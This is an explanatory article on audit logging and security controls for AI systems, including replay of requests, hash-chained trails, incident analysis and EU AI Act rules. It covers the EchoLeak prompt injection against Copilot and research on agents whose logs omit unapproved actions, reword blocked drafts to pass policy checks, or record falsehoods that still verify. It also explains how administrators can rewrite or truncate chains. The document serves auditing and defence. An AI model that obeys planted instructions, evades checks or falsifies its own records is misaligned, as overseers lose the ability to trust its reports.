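# Audit Records and Security Controls Around AI Models, and the Failures They Should Reveal

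## What surrounds a model, and what an audit record is

A chatbot or AI assistant consists of a language model and the software that carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The model is a very large set of trained numbers, called weights, that stay fixed during use. It takes in text as a series of short pieces, called tokens, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The serving layer is the hardware and software that run the model: routers, compilers, caches and the code that picks each output token. The application layer, between the user and the model, assembles the model's input text, keeps the conversation history, calls outside tools and sets defaults. Some engineers call this layer the harness. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls it scaffolding and includes it among the possible causes of an incident.

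These parts often belong to different organisations. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. When an answer goes wrong, each may hold only part of the evidence.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a ferry company has bought an assistant for its booking clerks, and a clerk types, "Move booking 5512 to Friday's sailing if the fare allows it." The message passes through components that are common in such systems. The first gives it a trace identifier, T-4821, and every later component copies the identifier into every record it writes. Without it, an investigator would have to guess which entries belong to this request and which to thousands of others.

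An authentication service first checks that the request comes from a valid login. This check is the start of access control, the rules and checks that decide what each user or program may read or do. The audit record can include the account, its role and whether the service accepted the request.

The application reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Many companies put a gateway in front of their model APIs. This service holds the keys, routes requests, sets limits and writes logs. The main security control at this point is keeping the keys safe, and the limits add to it. The gateway's record can identify the application, the key (by a label, never the key itself), the model requested and the company that received the request, but it cannot establish which model answered. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models by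 their outputs, points out that resellers and aggregators may route a request to any of dozens of suppliers, and that nothing in the exchange proves the advertised model produced the reply.

The application layer always adds text to the clerk's sentence before the model receives it. It places the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before the sentence and adds the earlier turns of the conversation. It also searches the company's files and inserts what it finds, in this case the fare rules. The search needs its own access control so that it returns only files this clerk may open. The system prompt needs change control, which means that someone reviews, approves and records changes to code, configuration and prompts before they go live. It is useful to record the version of each document and of the system prompt, the number of earlier turns, and a hash of the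 assembled text. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Changing the text changes the hash, so an investigator can compare hashes to confirm that two texts match, even though the audit record holds no readable copy.

The prompt now enters the serving layer. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which a load balancer checks which servers are healthy, directs traffic according to their capacity and groups requests into batches. Change control matters here too, because one wrong routing rule can misdirect a lot of traffic. The audit record can identify the server, its software version and a checksum of the weights. The chosen server caches intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Many customers may share that server, so the control is isolation,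 which means keeping one customer's data and requests apart from another's. The record can show whether the server reused a cache entry and whose entry it was.

Token selection comes next. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, set out the usual procedure. The model gives each possible token *i* a score, ℓᵢ. The sampling code discards the unlikely candidates (settings named top-k and top-p fix how many), draws a random number gᵢ for each of the rest, and outputs the token with the largest value of

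ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where T is the temperature. A starting number, the seed, determines all the random draws. Say that "Friday" scores 3.0 and "Saturday" 2.6, and that the seed yields draws of 0.1 and 0.9. At a temperature of 0.2 the totals are 3.02 and 2.78, and the assistant writes "Friday". At a temperature of 1 they are 3.1 and 3.5, and it writes "Saturday". Operators can restrict these settings. Microsoft's engineers did so after traffic with unusually high sampling values helped to overload their servers.

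In this case the output is a structured request to run a program that changes bookings. An output filter checks the request against the deployer's rules, and the application asks the clerk to confirm before it runs the tool. The result then goes back to the model, which writes the sentence the clerk reads. This second pass leaves further records under the same identifier. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency on a widely used format for connecting models to tools, advises treating any tool call as potentially high-risk. It recommends checking the parameters, giving the tool only the permissions it needs, running it in isolation and distrusting its output. It also advises logging every tool and model invocation with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. According to the agency, many implementations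 log nothing or only minimal operational data.

The first pass of T-4821 might leave these entries:

| Time | Component | What the record holds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.101 | Authentication | Account clerk-27, role "bookings" | Allowed |
| 14:02:07.118 | Gateway | Application "booking assistant", key label K-9, model requested, receiving company | Accepted |
| 14:02:07.160 | Retrieval | Fare rules, version 12, read for clerk-27 | One file returned, one withheld |
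| 14:02:07.171 | Prompt assembly | System prompt version 31, four earlier turns, hash of full text | Complete |
| 14:02:07.174 | Routing | Server S-14, software version 8.2, checksum of weights | Sent |
| 14:02:07.180 | Cache | Entry reused, owner: ferry company | Owner matches |
| 14:02:08.020 | Token selection | Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.95, seed 991, 64 tokens | Finished |
| 14:02:08.041 | Output filter | Rule set 7 | Passed |
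| 14:02:11.300 | Tool call | Change booking 5512 to Friday; clerk-27 confirmed at 14:02:11.050; hash of result | Success |

### Audit records, debugging logs and measurements

Each row is an audit record, a stored entry that identifies who or what did something, when, to which resource and with what result. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* reproduces the requirement in the US security standard NIST SP 800-171 that audit records include the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of those involved. The routing entry above does not name a person, and only the trace identifier links it to clerk-27.

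An audit trail is a time-ordered set of such records from which someone can reconstruct events. The definitions of *audit trail* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, stress that a reader must be able to follow an operation from its beginning to its result. For language models, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also calls for the trail to include human decisions, such as approvals, and to be tamper-evident. A reader of a tamper-evident trail can detect later changes to the records, for instance because each entry contains a hash of the one before, but the trail does not necessarily prevent them. The paper concedes that a trail establishes the order of events but leaves their causes to interpretation.

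OWASP's *C9*, advice from a software security foundation, observes that developers also keep logs for debugging, often with the same tools. Debugging logs serve a different purpose and are handled differently. A debugging log of T-4821 might note that a cache lookup took three milliseconds and that a second attempt at a connection worked. A developer can switch such lines off or delete them when the bug is gone. Security records need more protection, and OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* lists some of the measures: guarding their integrity, restricting who may read them and synchronising the clocks of all machines. Synchronisation matters because if the booking server's clock ran half a second slow, the table would show the booking changing before the clerk had confirmed it.

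Performance measurements usually summarise many requests. Ranganathan and colleagues tracked the time until the first token of an answer appears. For three quarters of requests, it was at most 0.21 seconds in April 2025 and 0.27 seconds in May. The increase is good evidence that the service slowed, but it doesn't show which file the assistant opened for clerk-27.

### A sound model in a faulty system

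A model's answer depends on its weights, the input, the settings and the computation that combines them. If the input, settings or computation are wrong, the same weights can produce worse behaviour, and a user will probably blame the model. The temperature example showed how a wrong setting can do this.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, found a case in which the model's input was at fault. They were testing a gateway under heavy load when two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the other's turn. The model then responded sensibly to a conversation that was missing a turn. Every request was reported as successful. They noticed the problem only because their test also scored how consistently the model kept to its assigned persona, and that score fell when many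 sessions ran at once.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of faulty computation in *Ekka*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 model the same arithmetic question about a sandwich order in two serving programs. In the reference program, the model added $15, $3 and $2, then the delivery fee and tip, and got the correct total of $29. In vLLM, a popular program built for speed, the model worked out the same three prices correctly but added them as 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. The cause was a mistake in vLLM's implementation of part of the model's attention mechanism, which governs what earlier text the model draws on. Accuracy on one standard benchmark fell by nearly 30%, but no error message appeared, and developers spent months on wrong explanations.

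### Loud and silent faults

Web software reports the result of each request with a number, such as 200 for success or 500 and above for a server failure. Pandey and Singh call a fault loud if it produces such an error code, a crash or another signal that ordinary monitoring catches. A fault is silent if the system returns a normal-looking answer instead of an error.

At 13:00 Pacific time on 24 June 2025, a misconfigured network routing rule began sending a significant part of the traffic on OpenAI's chat API to the wrong backend service. Most requests to that API failed until the company removed the rule at 13:13, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API*. OpenAI promised better monitoring and stricter change control, with tighter reviews and staged roll-outs for network changes. Customers could see the failure without an audit record, but after a fault like this, records help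 establish which rule changed and who approved it.

Microsoft's figures suggest how well operators handle faults of this sort. Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. The tally lists each one with an error code, and automatic alarms caught about 74% before a customer complained. But a fault that merely makes answers worse is unlikely to be listed as a serious incident, so these figures don't show that silent faults are rare. Silent faults seem more common in bug reports. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five programs for running models. Over 35% of the bugs caused no crash and showed up as wrong outputs, hangs and the like. Users notice hangs, so the silent share must be smaller.

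Pandey and Singh go further and argue that silent faults are the most severe, because nothing prompts anyone to repair them. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, which is too few to support a ranking. Their point about repair is more convincing. The three serving faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025 are a prominent example.

### Replaying a request

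A silent fault would leave every outcome in the table above looking normal. The other fields let an investigator test for such a fault by sending the same request to another server. Ezell and colleagues list the model version, temperature, seed and complete input among the details needed to reconstruct an incident. If a trusted server answers well where S-14 repeatedly answers badly, the fault lies in the serving layer. If every server gives the same bad answer, the weights or the prompt are more likely to be at fault. The prompt needs a separate check because a replay uses the recorded text. If the application had lost one of the clerk's earlier turns, the replay would lack it too, and only a comparison with the conversation on the clerk's screen would reveal the loss.

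Developers already work roughly this way. In the 70 resolved silent errors that Gu and colleagues examined, developers switched settings on and off in over 60% of cases and compared the output with another serving program's in about half. Some searched the version history for the change that introduced the error. Of the causes, 30.6% were in the serving program's own logic, 25.5% in the code that defines or configures a model, 24.5% in low-level routines for the processors and 19.4% in numerical rounding.

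The comparison is fair only if the same model is used both times. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an old name. OpenAI's API has a system_fingerprint field that helps customers track such changes.

Even then, two healthy servers can produce different outputs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition can depend on which other users' prompts are in the same batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another, and the answers diverged from that token on. Yuan, Li and colleagues also ran a small reasoning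 model on competition mathematics under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the top-scoring token. Its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at a common 16-bit precision, and not at all at 32-bit.

One mismatch is therefore weak evidence, so an investigator has to compare many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues run the recorded output through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and measure, at each position, how far the recorded token falls short of the one the copy would have chosen. They then compare the average gap with the range from correctly configured servers. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, a model whose weights had been cut to 4-bit precision. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 took a few thousand tokens to detect on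 one model, and was harder to detect on another when the correctly configured servers used different processors.

Operators can also make replays exact on fixed hardware by using routines whose results do not depend on the rest of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this option slowed the serving program SGLang by about 34% on average.

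## Two research proposals for what to record

An investigator can replay a request only if someone kept the right details of it. Two papers try to work out what those details are. Ezell and colleagues start with an incident that has already happened and work back to the records that would explain it. Ojewale and colleagues ask the organisation that builds or buys an AI system to keep a running account of what changed, when, and who authorised the change.

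### Working back from an incident

Ezell and colleagues write about agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with some independence. They take their approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the crew's errors back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's management. They argue that public databases of AI incidents cannot support this kind of analysis because the entries come from news articles and voluntary submissions. One database entry lists "distributional bias" as the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups. With fuller records, an analyst could have checked whether the developer's instructions to human raters had skewed the training.

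The paper sorts causes into three kinds. System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. For instance, a customer service agent might give only generic advice when a rate limit stops it from looking up past orders.

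Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task. The paper divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and illustrates them with a coding assistant adding payments to a website. The assistant might overlook code that already does part of the job, or miss that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly. It might build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists, or write the right code but leave out the error handling. These labels describe visible flaws in the output and do not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

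Most incidents have more than one kind of cause. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. The attack may succeed because the scaffolding did not filter the page, the page was available to the model, and the model treated the planted text as an instruction. Each cause suggests a different fix, often by a different organisation.

The framework covers much of the software around the model, but its list of causes has no entry for the serving layer. A calculation fault like the one that turned a $29 sandwich order into $100 would not clearly fit any of the listed causes. The paper does allow investigators to add factors, and it recommends that developers provide the original runtime environment when investigators need to rerun an incident.

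Investigators need three kinds of information to find out which causes apply. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. System documentation and access cover the agent's design, its change history and the means to run it again. Tool information describes what the agent could reach and what happened when it did. The table below condenses the paper's table and adds the paper's advice on what to include in an incident report and what the developer or deployer should keep for investigators.

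| Record | Causes it can reveal | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Non-sensitive or redacted parts | Full text |
| User prompts and outside information | Contextual | Non-sensitive or redacted parts | Full text |
| Logs of scaffolding components | System | Non-sensitive or redacted parts | All inputs and outputs |
| Reasoning traces, responses and actions | All three kinds | Non-sensitive or redacted parts | Full text, with times and identifiers |
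| Documentation and change logs | System | Links to public documents; exact model and system version | Training details; changes in each version |
| Settings such as temperature and seed | All three kinds, mainly through reconstruction | Non-sensitive settings | Remaining settings; supervised access to the system |
| Tool identity, version and permissions | Contextual | Basic description and instructions | How the agent gained access |
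| Tool activity | Contextual | Little by default | Calls attempted, data returned, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

The gateway test described earlier shows why the scaffolding has its own row. A conversation turn was lost when one of two processes overwrote the other's work, and only the component that stored the history could have recorded the overwrite.

The split between the last two columns mostly reflects how sensitive the information is. A user's prompts may contain personal details, and a developer may regard its scaffolding as a trade secret. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending that period if an investigation begins, and setting a longer one from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. They cite the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept business customers' inputs and outputs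 for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the company stores nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

### EchoLeak

The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker's email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. The firm published details in June, after Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

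The official public entry for EchoLeak, reproduced in the software vulnerability database GCVE (2025), contains very little detail. Microsoft's one-sentence description attributes the disclosure of information to "command injection", and the entry names no affected version. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation. If nobody used the flaw to cause harm, EchoLeak was a hazard and not an incident under the OECD definitions that Ezell and colleagues adopt, but their method applies to both.

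They could tell from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and that an outsider could put text in an inbox that Copilot read. That information did not show how the model had processed the text. The model might have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a genuine request, or it might have identified the command as suspect and followed it anyway.

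Three sets of records would have narrowed this down. Activity logs would show the email as Copilot received it, the prompts the scaffolding built from it and the resulting outputs. If a filter had checked the text, its log would show the result. The model's reasoning traces, the working text that some models produce before they answer, might indicate how it ranked the hidden instructions against the user's request. Documentation and change logs would show which defences existed before the repair and what the repair changed.

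That last set matters most to customers because a patch may remove the weakness or only block the route that the researchers reported, and the public description is consistent with either. Aim Security could document the attack from outside Copilot, but only Microsoft could supply the internal records.

### Decisions as entries in the log

Ojewale and colleagues focus more on the months of choices behind an exchange than on the exchange itself. In one of their invented scenarios, a retail bank builds a mortgage assistant called BankGPT. The bank buys a base model and trains it further on customer service transcripts, after a risk committee has approved both. Engineers then write the prompt templates, connect the product catalogue, set guardrails and release the assistant to some customers. Months later, a customer complains after BankGPT recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters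 then judge unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

The bank now has to find out which version produced the answer, which template and settings it used, whether this customer belonged to the approved group, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and old emails. The paper proposes bringing it together in three layers.

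The capture layer consists of small pieces of code, called emitters, in the tools that staff already use. When a training run ends, a template changes or a guardrail blocks an answer, the emitter writes an event in a standard format. People can also write events through a short form on the command line. The store layer adds each event to the end of a log and never overwrites an earlier one. In the use layer, a reviewer checks the log for tampering, filters it by model or deployment, compares two releases and exports the relevant part. Each export can add an entry to the log, recording who looked at the evidence.

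Every event has the same core fields: an event identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a space for details, the hash of the previous entry and the entry's own hash. A digital signature is optional. The shared identifiers let a reviewer connect the committee's approval of a dataset to the model trained on it and to the answers that model gave customers months later.

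Human decisions come in three types. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, within stated limits. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that a licence covers the intended use. Each one includes the name of the person responsible, the reason, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents.

Suppose BankGPT has not been tested on self-employed applicants. A risk officer could record a waiver that lets the pilot go ahead for salaried customers only. If a later entry shows a manager extending the assistant to all customers, a reviewer can see that the extension broke the waiver's condition and who ordered it. Software could make the same comparison, and the paper suggests sector-specific rules for it to check, such as requiring approval before any high-risk system is deployed. Software could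 not reliably check the same facts if they were recorded only in an email thread.

The trail would not show why BankGPT recommended that mortgage. If a new prompt template went live two days before the conversation, the template is a possible cause, but the timing does not prove it. The bank could test this by replaying the conversation with the old and new templates, if it still has the conversation.

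The two papers differ on how much text to keep. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text. Their trial software stores a hash of each request and response, and they propose linking the trail to fuller logs with stricter access. Nobody could recover a lost answer from its hash. Ezell and colleagues want the complete text, at least for a time. A 30-day limit can be too short, since a mortgage application can easily take longer. The most workable compromise is probably to keep the trail for years and the text for a shorter period that suits the use, because stored conversations carry serious privacy risks.

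### A hash chain over three entries

An audit trail is weak evidence if anyone with access can quietly rewrite it. Ojewale and colleagues therefore link their entries in a hash chain, using the formula

h_i = SHA-256(event_i, h_(i−1))

Here event_i is the text of entry i, h_(i−1) is the hash of the entry before it, and h_i is the hash the log stores for entry i. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that produces 64-character values, and its design makes it impractical to find a different text with the same value. For the first entry, the software uses the word GENESIS in place of the previous hash.

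BankGPT's log might contain the following three entries. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk committee approves BankGPT version 4 | GENESIS | a3f1 |
| 2 | Risk officer waives one test, for salaried customers only | a3f1 | 5c90 |
| 3 | Manager extends BankGPT to all customers | 5c90 | e27b |

After the complaint, someone changes "salaried customers only" in entry 2 to "all customers" so that the extension looks legitimate. A reviewer then runs the verification program. For entry 1, it computes SHA-256(event₁, GENESIS) and gets a3f1, which matches the log. For entry 2, it computes SHA-256(edited event₂, a3f1) and gets 91d4, but the log has 5c90, so the program reports the first mismatch at entry 2.

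If the person had also replaced the stored hash of entry 2 with 91d4, the check would pass at entry 2 and fail at entry 3, which still lists 5c90 as the previous hash. Either way, the reviewer learns roughly where the alteration is, but not the original wording or who changed it.

### What an intact chain can miss

The formula is public and uses no secret key, so anyone who controls the whole log can also recompute entry 3. The altered log would then end in a new hash, say 0b6e, and pass every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genetic designs for biosecurity risks, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. The chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without full control, but not a rewrite by the administrator. Adding a secret key to the calculation helps against an intruder who can write to the log but does not have the key.

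Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Without entry 3, BankGPT's trail would be a correctly linked approval and waiver, with no sign that anyone had exceeded the waiver. As *BioFirewall* points out, the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the trail.

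In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much tampering the chain alone reveals. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. They also tested a forked log, in which two versions share a beginning and then diverge, so a dishonest operator could show each auditor a different one. Checking either version by itself never exposed the fork.

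The remedy is an anchor, a copy of the latest hash that the log's owner cannot change. If an outside party holds the hash e27b and the entry count, 3, it will notice if the log ends in 0b6e or has only two entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, suggests publishing the hash to locked storage or to an append-only public register. Its chain covers hashes of sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase personal data on schedule and still verify the chain.

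Bindschaedler and colleagues anchored their log to a public blockchain and then detected the fork in all ten trials. With one anchor for every 100 events, they estimate a cost per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Entries made since the last anchor remain exposed, for up to 100 seconds at one event per second. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a shared timestamping service sufficient for two companies that already trust it. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

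An anchor still protects only what somebody wrote down. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the fourth email undecided until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, identifies the sender.

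During the month, the agent could send three approved emails, or it could send the same three plus a fourth that nobody approved and leave the fourth out of its log. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot tell them apart and has no grounds to certify the firm's claim. Signatures and anchors do not help, because they would be identical too. A second record would help if someone outside the agent team writes it and every email has to pass through it.

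Refuting the claim takes less evidence. Another email in the example has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no matching grant in the log of the server that issues permissions. If that log is complete, one such email disproves the firm's statement, even if half the other records are missing. Zhao adds that the click in the chat window shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, not what the person understood.

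In the ferry company's case, the booking system could provide the second record, because it stores every change to a booking whether or not the assistant's software logged the tool call. Comparing the two records would reveal changes missing from the assistant's log and logged changes that never took place.

### Reasoning, delegation and the full list of fields

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) criticise the scheme of Ojewale and colleagues on different grounds. They say it follows a model through training, release and monitoring, but not the steps an agent takes while it works. The criticism is mostly right. The scheme has events for requests, responses and triggered guardrails, but none for tool calls, retries or tasks that one agent hands to another.

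Nian and colleagues use the example of an agent that emails customer data to show why such steps matter. The log contains a database query and a sent email, and nothing looks wrong. It omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, the rewording that followed, and the human approval of the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from one reworded to get past the check. They also prove that if a rule depends on information that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many other events are recorded. Zhao found such a gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

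International guidance on agents, which grew out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, AI companies and government institutes in Singapore, covers both reasoning and delegation. One of its ten principles is auditability, defined as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. Compared with the core fields of Ojewale and colleagues, its main addition is the agent's reasoning, including how it broke down the goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its choices. It also recommends that users be able to inspect what an agent did on their behalf.

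Researchers disagree about whether to record a model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it because it can bear on all three kinds of cause, though they warn that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, arguing that reasoning traces differ between models and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that contracts may forbid logging them. They instead record the action the model proposed and the action the software then carried out. Their choice seems sound for settling who did what, but an investigator who wants to know why an agent followed a planted instruction will probably still want the trace as a lead to test by replay, not as proof.

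The Singapore guidance also covers audit trails that cross company boundaries. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping their records coherent. It doesn't specify how, but other papers propose methods. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that each delegated action carry the identity of the agent that requested it, the hash of the request in that agent's own log, and the limits of its authority. An auditor can then follow the link from one company's log to the other's. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a company unwilling to share its log publish a signed reference to the relevant entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version.

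The next table combines the fields these papers ask for with the serving-layer details from the ferry example, which the papers mostly pass over.

| Question | Fields worth recording |
|---|---|
| When did it happen, and as part of what? | Event identifier, time, trace identifier shared by all components, type of event |
| Who acted? | User, program or agent; any agent that delegated the task; the limits of the authority it passed on |
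| What was running? | Versions of the model, system prompt, application code, tools and serving software; server; checksum of weights; dataset and deployment identifiers |
| With which settings? | Temperature, other sampling settings, seed, active guardrails, customer group in a staged release |
| What did the model receive? | User prompt, earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool results, or hashes of them with a pointer to the full text |
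| What did it propose, and what ran? | Tool name and exact arguments, as the model proposed them and as the software executed them |
| Which checks applied? | Rule, version of the rule, verdict, blocked attempts, retries and fallbacks |
| Who approved it? | Person, time, the text shown to that person, the exact action covered, reason, conditions and expiry date |
| What was the effect? | Response, data returned, errors, state of the tool before and after |
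| What had changed beforehand? | Training, configuration, release, rollback, waiver and incident entries |
| Can others rely on the entry? | Previous hash, own hash, signature, latest outside anchor, name of the independent second record |

A company does not need all of this for every request. A chatbot without tools has no tool state to record, and each release decision needs one entry, not one per conversation. Logging laws cover some of these fields and leave many to the company. Exact arguments deserve priority for any action that is hard to reverse, because many rules depend on them.

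### Evidence from tests

Neither of the two main proposals has been field-tested. Ezell and colleagues tried their framework only on public information about EchoLeak, and note that no secure system yet exists for sharing the sensitive records it calls for. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program, which shows that ordinary training and serving software can produce an audit trail with few code changes. They leave to future studies whether auditors would find the trail useful or companies would behave differently because of it.

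Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Nian and colleagues describe a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event.

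Structured fields also made searching easier in their trials. They planted a prompt injection in an artificial log and looked for the relevant guardrail check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a query on the structured fields returned only the correct one. However, they designed both the failure and the questions, and a mature commercial logging system would have been a tougher comparison than a plain text file.

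Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *Hearsay*. They ran five existing agent programs on 14 coding tasks and gave the resulting records to AI examiners from three companies. The examiners correctly named the fault in the code in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs when they had the record, but in no more than 17% when they had only the finished code. A panel of five people identified the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks. The percentages may be somewhat high, because human graders marked a sample of the examiners' answers more strictly than the AI graders had. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that records help people and models find out what went wrong.

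The same readers were poor at detecting false records. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the reader who best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. A human panel caught 37% of the altered copies. A hash chain did worse when the record was false from the start. In 28 runs, the researchers made an agent program write something untrue or leave something out, and its own chain passed verification every time.

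They then kept a second log, outside the agent program, which recorded the program's traffic with the model and the processes it started, and compared the two logs automatically. In a trial with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The outside log took up almost three times as much storage space as the records it checked. Each task lasted at most seven minutes and one team ran the whole set-up, so it remains unknown how well the method would work in a large company.

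The second log also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the program rejected the reply, asked for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet each looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

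## What the EU AI Act and security standards require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, adopted in 2024, requires some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, managing migration and identifying people by their faces. Annex I covers AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The ferry company's booking assistant would probably fall under neither annex, so these rules would not require anyone to log what it does.

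### Article 12

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be built to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime, according to the legal text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*. Notes that staff type up afterwards would not satisfy this requirement.

The logs have to cover events that help identify when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when someone has substantially modified it. They also have to cover events relevant to post-market monitoring, which is the provider's duty to keep collecting evidence about a system after it goes on sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in daily use.

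For most systems the article stops there. It does not mention a time, a user, a model version or a prompt. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a police database. Logs of these systems must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
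- the identity of the people who verified the result.

With these four items, an investigator could trace a wrongful match to a particular image and to the people who confirmed it. A missed match would be much harder to study, because the minimum does not include searches that found nobody. It also leaves out the software version and the degree of similarity required for a match. Without those details, an investigator might not be able to tell whether an error came from a poor photograph or a badly chosen setting.

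### Keeping the logs

Article 19, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

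Six months is a minimum, so a company that deletes everything after six months does not automatically comply. A general retention policy may not be enough either. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that many mid-sized companies have such a policy but no proof that it covers the specific AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs.

If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

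### The security duty in Article 15

*Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy level in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and it must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. The article lists attacks specific to AI, including tampering with training data and giving a model inputs designed to cause mistakes.

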